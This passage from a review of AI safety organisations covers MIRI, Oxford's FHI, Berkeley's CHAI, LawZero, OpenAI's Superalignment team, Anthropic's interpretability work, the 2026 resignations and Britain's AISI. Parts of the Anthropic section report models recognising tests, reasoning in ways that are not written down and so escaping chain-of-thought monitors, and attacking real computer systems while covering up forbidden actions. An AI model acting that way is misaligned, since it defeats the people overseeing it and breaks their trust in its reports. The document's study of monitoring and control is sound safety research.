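By the end of 2023, MIRI's leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to control superhuman AI before somebody built it. They had also seen politicians and the public take the danger more seriously after ChatGPT's release. In a strategy update, MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that regulators badly needed technical work on safety standards.

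Two years later, MIRI (2025) described a very different institute. About seven people worked on communication, and another team was drafting an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI said members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

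Donors have been generous to the new MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors and a matching grant brought in $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. This money may do a lot of good, but very little of it will fund the kind of research that MIRI spent a decade trying to produce.

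MIRI was exceptionally free because no university or company could redirect it. Its leaders had definite plans, and from about 2018 it was not especially short of money. But it had no good way to test its ideas, and it lacked staff who had worked closely with the kind of AI that succeeded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found only one staff member with much hands-on machine learning experience. MIRI could have hired more such people, but it didn't believe their methods would lead to safe AI, so money alone would not have changed whom it looked for.

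### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, as part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute gave the subject a respectability that MIRI could not. In 2012 Muehlhauser thought the two complemented each other, because Oxford's name brought credibility and academic publications, while MIRI could be less cautious than a university.

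The institute's best-known product is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Soares observed that serious people talked in circles about the subject in the 1990s, but a 14-year-old could now skip the confusion by reading Bostrom. The institute also did technical work. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, worked with three people from DeepMind on how an AI system might manipulate the process by which it learns what people want.

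The institute also trained people who went on to work elsewhere. Its scholars' programme paid people early in their careers to explore for two years before they settled on a subject. Its AI governance group left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The group's founder, Allan Dafoe, went to DeepMind. Owain Evans worked at the institute for years and later founded his own safety lab.

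The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered it up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it on condition that hiring went well. In 2020, according to the institute, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

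Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute since its early years, wrote its final report. He blamed a slow university bureaucracy that didn't suit a small, fast-moving institute. One small grant took 308 emails before the institute could spend it, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. But Sandberg also thought the institute should have put more effort into getting on with the faculty it belonged to, and that it had misjudged how other parts of the university would interpret its messages.

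Oxford gave a much shorter explanation. It said that it regularly considered how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute as a result. It recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. This doesn't explain the freeze. A faculty may have good reason to worry about a large group on temporary contracts, many of them not philosophers, because it is responsible for them when a donor leaves, but Oxford did not make that argument in public. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university condemned the email. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so this episode can't explain why it was imposed, though it is unlikely to have helped the institute.

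Oxford had given the institute credibility, but it could also stop the institute from hiring. A donor can't easily protect against this, because a university controls its own contracts however much outside money it receives. The closure was still a smaller loss than that of a whole institute, because many of its people had already taken their skills to other organisations. The field lost whatever they would have done better together in Oxford.

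### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI, told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on the dangers of AI was the lack of a technical framework. Researchers had no agreed way to state the problem or to tell whether they had made progress. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he proposed starting with a one- to two-week retreat for about a dozen researchers. They would probably need a few more years to publish a framework and some useful results. He thought a government agency was likely to fund a full research programme only after that.

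A retreat costs very little, so Russell was describing a field that wasn't yet ready for large sums of money. He also saw social obstacles, since many experts took warnings about AI as an attack on their subject and had other work with quicker rewards. He ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI in the late 1990s and came away thinking most people in the field weren't interested.

Within three years he had a framework and a centre. In 2016, he and three colleagues at Berkeley, including the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposed that a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences without being sure what they are, and learn about them from what the person does. The group then used this idea to study when a machine would let someone switch it off.

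Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it first asks the owner, who knows the true value and switches the robot off when the action would do harm, the expected value is 6. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of the action,

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

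so a robot that wants what its owner wants never loses by leaving the decision to an owner who judges correctly. The advantage shrinks as the owner makes mistakes. If the owner judges wrongly with probability *p*, asking is worth 6 − 10*p*, which is no better than acting once *p* reaches 40 per cent. It also disappears if the robot is already certain what *u* is.

This is a framework in Russell's sense, because other researchers can change an assumption and work out what follows. But companies don't build today's leading systems this way. Nobody writes uncertainty about human preferences into a large language model as precisely as the mathematics requires, so the work has probably influenced how people think about safety more than how products work.

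Russell had expected to need money from government agencies, but the $5,555,550 grant of 2016 came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation. The foundation thought he was more focused on the risks that concerned it than any comparably senior academic it knew of. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from a US defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of this or soon would. The foundation understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantial additional money, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that money soon.

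That is unusually good evidence that a grant made a difference, at least to whether the centre existed. The seven professors who joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators already had posts at Berkeley, Cornell or Michigan. In a headcount, they belong with the 12 in the invented lab, so the centre had to add value by turning more of their attention to safety and by giving students somewhere to work on it.

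When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation in the field reasonably good. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre could spend $2 million a year only if Russell raised nearly as much again or spent the grant faster than planned.

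The foundation's 2021 renewal suggests that it was satisfied. The renewal was worth more than $2.2 million a year, which alone would cover more than the spending the forecast required. But a renewal five years after the original grant doesn't show what the centre was spending after two. The forecast was also a modest test of success, because spending doesn't measure what a centre produces, and the people who were to judge the centre's reputation advised the foundation that had paid for it. Still, few donors record forecasts that could prove wrong, and a collection of them would be more useful than most of the praise in grant announcements.

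The centre's graduates are perhaps its most valuable product. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rohin Shah went to work on safety at DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit safety lab. Anca Dragan, one of the seven professors, later took charge of AI safety at Google DeepMind. These are some of the best-known names, so they are weak evidence of how a typical student fared. Shah's case does show how a centre can bring someone into a field. He began his doctorate on programming languages and switched when he became interested in AI safety, and by then Berkeley had a centre where he could study it.

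Of the three institutes, this one provides the best evidence for large gifts, but the results also depended on Russell. He had a research plan, students, able colleagues and a reputation that made the subject safer for other academics, and the money let him use all of these at once. If the foundation had offered the same $5.6 million to a university without anyone like him, the gift might have produced much less research.

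### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is even better known than Russell. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors that included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. At MIRI's 2025 rate of spending, the money would last about four years. Bengio expected it to pay for roughly 18 months of research, because LawZero means to build AI systems as well as write about them.

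Bengio's plan resembles the tool AI Karnofsky described in 2012. LawZero wants to develop what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guard by estimating the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

A systems administrator had already pointed out an obstacle to keeping AI systems as tools in the comments on Karnofsky's critique. When a program reliably gave him good answers, he let it act on them without asking him, because approving every step wasted his time. Companies have the same reason to turn tools into agents, and they have done so. LawZero's guard partly avoids this problem because it could work alongside agents instead of replacing them. But a guard has to be good enough to recognise what a very capable agent is doing,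 and the leading companies can spend far more than $30 million on the agent.

LawZero started with most of what the earlier institutes lacked: a famous leader with a plan, access to students from one of the world's largest academic centres for machine learning, and no university faculty or company in charge of it. Researchers can also test a guard by giving it harmful and harmless actions and counting its mistakes. LawZero's weak point is computing power. If it fails for that reason, more money might have saved it, which would make its failure very different from MIRI's. After 18 months, it is too early to call LawZero a success or a failure. MIRI took three years to give up on its private research, and the Berkeley centre's first graduates took longer than that to become well known.

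### Why these histories cannot settle the question

We can't observe how MIRI would have done without the extra money, or how the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would have done outside a university, so the closest comparison is between the two. In 2015 each spent about $1 million to $2 million and worked on similar concerns, but FHI was part of Oxford and MIRI had no well-known host. FHI published more than MIRI, but Oxford eventually closed it, while MIRI survived. The two also had different founders, hired different kinds of people and worked in different countries, so the host may not explain the difference.

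Asking more questions about each lab doesn't help much when there are so few cases. If each of the five questions had a yes or no answer, there would be 32 possible combinations, and four labs can illustrate at most four of them. MIRI was short of both a good test of its ideas and experience of machine learning, so people can cite it whether they think a lab needs the first or that the second matters most.

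These four are also atypical. *Timeline of AI safety* lists at least 17 other organisations and research centres that started between 2013 and 2022, including small groups little known outside the field, such as Ought and Median Group. Prominent labs, like successful fields, leave the best records. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that people who compare a new organisation with such examples expect too much of it.

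Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in how these histories are told. MIRI described its own strategy, and Sandberg worked for the institute whose end he recorded. Staff at MIRI and Berkeley read Open Philanthropy's accounts of their grants before publication. The critics weren't neutral either, since Amodei and Olah, who advised on the 2016 review, later helped found a company that makes the kind of AI MIRI considers too dangerous to build. The most credible statements are admissions that hurt the people who made them, such as Yudkowsky's that he couldn't run his own institute and Soares's that his favourite project had failed. An institute's account of how somebody else destroyed it deserves more caution, even when it includes details such as email counts.

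## Case histories of safety teams inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, who helped assess MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, had a very different idea of how to do safety research. He was working at OpenAI when a blogger summarised his views in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also helps with problems people have today, and that researchers can work on it the same way as any other part of machine learning.

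Amodei's main example was goals. An intelligent system has to predict what will happen, choose actions and have something it is trying to achieve. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, which they could study using goals that are easy to state, such as winning at Go. He worried that if people had little practice at giving machines complicated goals by the time human-level AI arrived, they might get it wrong. His group had recently tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on such goals, with people comparing pairs of short video clips. A model learned to predict their judgments, so people needed to compare clips only when the model's predictions were uncertain.

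Research of this kind gets quick feedback, which MIRI's mathematics never got. But a company already has its own reasons to pay for research that makes its products work, so it is unclear how much safety researchers add. Amodei argued that companies would still do too little, because research on safety and on understanding networks brings more benefit in the long run than the short run. He also argued that there were many more promising directions than researchers, so what got studied depended heavily on what the researchers found interesting. If he was right, a safety-minded researcher adds value at a company mainly by changing which problems get attention first.

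A company can give a safety researcher models nobody outside has seen, the computing power to experiment on them, and a way to apply their work directly to products that millions of people use. Investors and customers pay for all this, so a company's safety team costs donors nothing, although it may hire people the donors would have liked to fund. The company can also withdraw this support, because it decides who gets computing power, what the team may publish and whether the team exists.

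### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that nobody knew how to do this. Existing methods relied on people to judge what an AI system does, and people can't reliably judge a system that understands much more than they do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems, as Leike explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

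The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the work. To make sure they could trust it, they planned to use other AI systems to help judge its answers, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside its neural network. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

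A plan like this needs computing power even more than it needs staff, so the most important part of the announcement was OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, for use over the next four years. The first members added less, because they came from other teams at OpenAI. They included most of its earlier alignment team, as Leike said in a post that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

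The pledge left unclear how much computing power the team would receive each year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that one person familiar with the team said nobody ever told it whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, when AI companies were buying chips as fast as they could. If OpenAI's supply doubled every year, a team that received 20 per cent of the 2023 amount every year would have 20 per cent of the company's computing power in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If it received 5 per cent of the 2023 amount every year, its share would fall to about 0.6 per cent by the fourth.

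The team's best-known paper came out that December. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman AI, so the researchers used a weak model to stand in for people. They trained a strong model on the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much better it did than the weak one. For example, the weak model might get 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong one 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong one gets 80 per cent after training on the weak one's answers, it has recovered two thirds of the difference.

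In the real experiment, a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model, brought GPT-4 roughly to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs. Still, the experiment was a new way to study a problem that had seemed impossible to test. At the time, only people inside OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 to try it.

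In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become less important to the company than "shiny products".

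OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike in a joint post and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to rely more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. That is a respectable scientific position, fairly close to Amodei's in 2017, but it doesn't explain why the company refused the team chips for experiments.

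A defender of OpenAI could add to what Altman and Brockman said. The company had promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not strictly to one team, and had said that many teams would contribute. Only ten months of the four years had passed. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could still have kept its promise after the team was gone. Nobody outside the company could check, because it had never said how it would count the computing power.

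The people Kahn interviewed disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the rest of the board to fire Altman, who soon returned. With Sutskever sidelined, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for computing power. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. All these sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. But they had good reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it.

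On paper, OpenAI's Superalignment team had nearly everything a safety lab could want, including famous leaders with a research plan, able colleagues, ways to test ideas and the best models of the day. But it was not independent of the company. OpenAI had plenty of money and computing power and had publicly promised the team a share, but that promise could not guarantee that the team would get it. To avoid this problem, a donor could give a lab its own computing budget under a contract, but a company has little reason to sign away control of its scarcest resource.

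### Anthropic and its interpretability team

Leike soon joined Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. They meant to build advanced AI more carefully than their rivals. The company released its first commercial model two years later, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society*, and argues that building such systems gives it information nobody else has.

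Interpretability is a good test of what a rich company can achieve, because Anthropic has paid for a large team under one of the subject's pioneers, Chris Olah, since its early days. The team wanted to explain what every part of a network does. It reported one of its first successes in a March 2022 paper on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper describes induction heads, small parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it there will follow again. The team argued that these may be the main reason a model can learn from examples in the text a user gives it.

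Explaining a whole network turned out to be much harder. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a history of the subject, describes how researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as a neuron for cats, but no such simple arrangement existed. In 2023, Anthropic's team made progress by looking at combinations. If neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair" and 2 and 3 mean "bread", then three neurons can stand for three concepts, though none has a meaning of its own. The small model the team studied had 512 neurons, which form 130,816 pairs, and larger networks have far more combinations. The researchers trained a separate AI system to find the meaningful combinations, one of which seemed to represent God.

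Tens of millions of dollars then went into the subject. By 2024 and 2025 the results looked disappointing. Methods that worked on the small models often failed on real ones, and different teams that mapped the same network got different maps. The combination for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

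The most useful results came from narrower questions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, a researcher at the rival company Google DeepMind praised Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity associated with recognising a test, and weakening it sometimes made the model behave worse. They could do this before release, which outsiders seldom can, and they did not need a complete explanation of the network.

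In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks fully. The team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalise. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, and the need for partial explanations had become urgent.

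One reason is that companies monitor their models largely by reading what the models write, including their step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. If models do more of their reasoning this way, somebody has to examine their internal activity. Another reason is that models from Anthropic and other companies had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team is now having more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools in its products. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

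Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this change was scientific and how much came from working in a company. A horizon of 18 months suits a business that has to release new models, and Amodei had predicted in 2017 that companies would neglect research with distant benefits. But Anthropic's staff also expect extremely capable AI soon, which makes it reasonable to stop working on a map that might take ten years. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making powerful AI go well, and to measure its progress by experiment. The two teams may have drawn the same lesson from the same disappointing evidence, or felt the same commercial pressure.

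The history partly supports the argument that money can't buy ideas. Five years of good funding, excellent researchers and privileged access produced practical tools, but not the full explanation the team wanted. A team that had worked only on theory might have ended those years with nothing usable.

The original goal may not be hopeless either. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own early evidence. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, he estimated that about 90 per cent of what he counted as separate neuron roles had one main job. Some OpenAI employees treated this as a historic breakthrough, while many interpretability researchers thought it was good but not historic. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position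 between the two and warned that the result does not mean researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls that Olah himself had once suggested that much of a network might be like unobservable dark matter.

If Cammarata is largely right, the big companies' teams turned away from full explanation just as it was becoming possible. His example would also weaken the case for working inside a leading AI company, because he did part of his work on a public model.

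### Whether safety-minded companies sped up the race

A safety team inside a company can do excellent work and still leave the world worse off if its reputation helps the company build dangerous AI sooner. Critics have long made this charge against OpenAI, as in the argument over Open Philanthropy's grant, and now make it even more often against Anthropic. They say Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic to do more carefully what OpenAI was doing, but in doing so gave OpenAI a strong competitor and both companies a reason to hurry.

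Amodei's own earlier views help explain why this would be serious. In 2017 he thought that the risk would be much higher if human-level AI came quickly, through little more than larger versions of existing methods, because safety research would have less time to catch up. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by *k* percentage points, and a company brings dangerous AI forward by *t* years. If the company's research and good example lower the risk by *b* points, it does good overall only if

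*b* > *k* × *t*.

If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 4 points and the company shortens the time to prepare by half a year, it has to lower the risk by more than 2 points to make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured these quantities. Critics generally think *t* is large. Defenders think *t* is small because others would have built the same systems at about the same time, so even a modest *b* would be enough.

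Amodei's defence appears in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes and criticises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they do it. Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by adopting responsible practices that its competitors will feel they have to copy. Amodei says many recruits join because of such practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

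Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that other companies copy both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the trade-off is worthwhile. He also points out, and Amodei accepts, that a company can set an example without having the best model.

The quarrel became more specific in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI laws, listed things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its mission. It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was spending heavily to speed up AI research with AI. Claude already led 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. The company had also given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*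 (2026) also mentions the dropped pledge. As OpenAI had done with its 20 per cent commitment, Anthropic withdrew in one way or another from a safety commitment once it became difficult to keep.

Amodei answered with his own list, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* presents alongside Calvin's. Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law, delayed a model called Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, quarrelled with the US defence department, and filtered out dangerous biology very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, but suspects that in several cases it had less choice than it seemed.

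Both lists are probably accurate, but answering the question about *t* requires knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, which neither list shows. The lists are better evidence about *b*. They suggest that a safety-minded company will act differently from other companies when doing so costs it some revenue, but not when it would lose its place among the leading companies.

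### The resignations of 2026 and the case for staying

This dispute moved from blogs to the front pages on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon worked on pretraining, the main stage in making a model more capable, rather than on a safety team. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up money by leaving.

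Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected that pressure to win would eventually make companies skip steps. He had moved from OpenAI because Anthropic was known for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to the Greek site reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. This is a small piece of evidence for the critics, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire someone to make its models more powerful. But one case can't show how often that happens, and he had already been doing the same job at OpenAI.

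Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Because he has little to gain by exaggerating his own team's failure, his statement is strong evidence that money, talent and access to the best models have not been enough so far, though it doesn't mean that the team's research is worthless.

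Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed on Anthropic's safety team, had already left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He also worries that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he decided he could do more about this from outside.

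David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches, quit the company. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared, and that the time for trial and error was over. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring models more closely during training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

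On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and says he doesn't judge those who stay. But he thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because safety sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. A month later, in CBS News' interview *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he went further and said that even the companies' safety researchers contribute to the danger in some ways. Bengio has an interest in people taking his advice, since he leads LawZero, which needed staff and had just won more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. That doesn't make him wrong, and the new money gives people who leave another place to work.

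The effect of his advice depends on who follows it. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company gets slightly slower at making powerful models, at least until it replaces him. When a safety researcher leaves, the effect depends on the replacement. If the company finds someone equally good from outside safety, the field gains a researcher. If it hires from a nonprofit, two researchers have swapped jobs. If nobody as good will take the post, the company still builds its next model but checks it less well. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay far more than any nonprofit, so they will usually fill the post, but experienced safety researchers are scarce and the replacement may well know less.

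Staying makes the most sense for people whose work requires what only a company has, and much less for a theorist who could work anywhere. Someone who builds the monitors that Anthropic runs on its own models, or who can argue against a release in the week the company decides on it, would lose most of that influence by leaving. The case for staying also assumes that insiders would speak up or leave if things got bad enough, but Coxon described people who were nearly resigned to the race and kept quiet because they thought it would happen anyway. High salaries and valuable shares probably make that attitude harder to resist, especially since Anthropic's public share sale in November made many of its employees rich.

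Resigning in public can achieve something that staying can't. Within days of Coxon's announcement, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Some supporters of faster AI development saw the episode as a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies, but Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and asked people in AI safety for advice afterwards. Later resignations are unlikely to have the same effect. Robinson himself wrote that leaving OpenAI in protest had become something of a cliché.

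The strongest reason to stay at an AI company, access, may also be getting weaker as outsiders gain access too. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This looks like the race to the top that Amodei describes. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models have learned to work secretly against their developers. It may examine some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

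In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but notes that the agreements fall well short of the access Altman promised in September. OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily, and it can choose not to do so again unless a law requires it.

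## Case histories of government AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models, some of them before release. The companies agreed to this testing, since no British law makes them let outsiders test their models. AISI is the world's best-funded government body of its kind, so it is the clearest example of what public money can add to the research that donors and companies already pay for.

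### How Britain set up its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to a May 2026 *New York Times* article that The Indian Express reprinted. His government then formed a Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce spent four months building a team that could test the latest models. On 2 November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

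The new institute had a clear purpose from the start. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives its mission as preventing rapid advances in AI from taking the country by surprise. Its first task was to prepare tests for the powerful models that companies were expected to release the next year. The government also promised it priority access to a new national supercomputer. By January 2024 the institute was advertising for leaders of separate teams on cyberattacks and on loss of control over AI, according to a notice from Dstl, a government defence laboratory.

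By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 100 technical staff in its annual report (DSIT, 2026). In October the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The trade association techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the budget and called the increase a welcome win in its *Budget Bytes*. Technology companies evidently don't regard AISI as a threat, perhaps because its work is useful to them or because it can't stop them from doing anything.

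### Hiring on public pay

AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion.

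These people wanted something other than money, which supports the argument that a lab can attract good researchers for below-market pay. But AISI can offer things few other employers can, such as colleagues from the intelligence agencies, early access to many companies' models and direct contact with ministers. A new nonprofit that offered the same pay without these advantages would probably have more trouble recruiting.

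Hiring rules were an obstacle as well as low pay. The British civil service normally has to fill jobs through open competition, which is slow, while leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, whose *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed.

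The Commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, provided that the jobs were of an agreed type and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly, and the Commission raised the limit as it gained confidence in the process. The Commission now publishes the more senior appointments and has extended the method to other organisations. DSIT confirmed in its *Response* to questions about such hiring that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI.

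A department with £360 million and ordinary hiring rules would still have lost many candidates while it completed its own paperwork, so money alone would not have solved this problem. The Future of Humanity Institute had a similar problem with Oxford University and never solved it. AISI had the advantage that the Prime Minister's office wanted it to succeed.

The exceptions are also only temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month appointment. A researcher on such terms has to think about the next job within a year or so, and several of Resolution's founders came from AISI. If departing staff stay in safety research, AISI still adds value as a place to learn the work. If they were already safety researchers at a company or a nonprofit before joining, public money has mostly moved them between employers.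 Nobody has published figures on where AISI's staff came from and where they went.

### Seeing models before the public does

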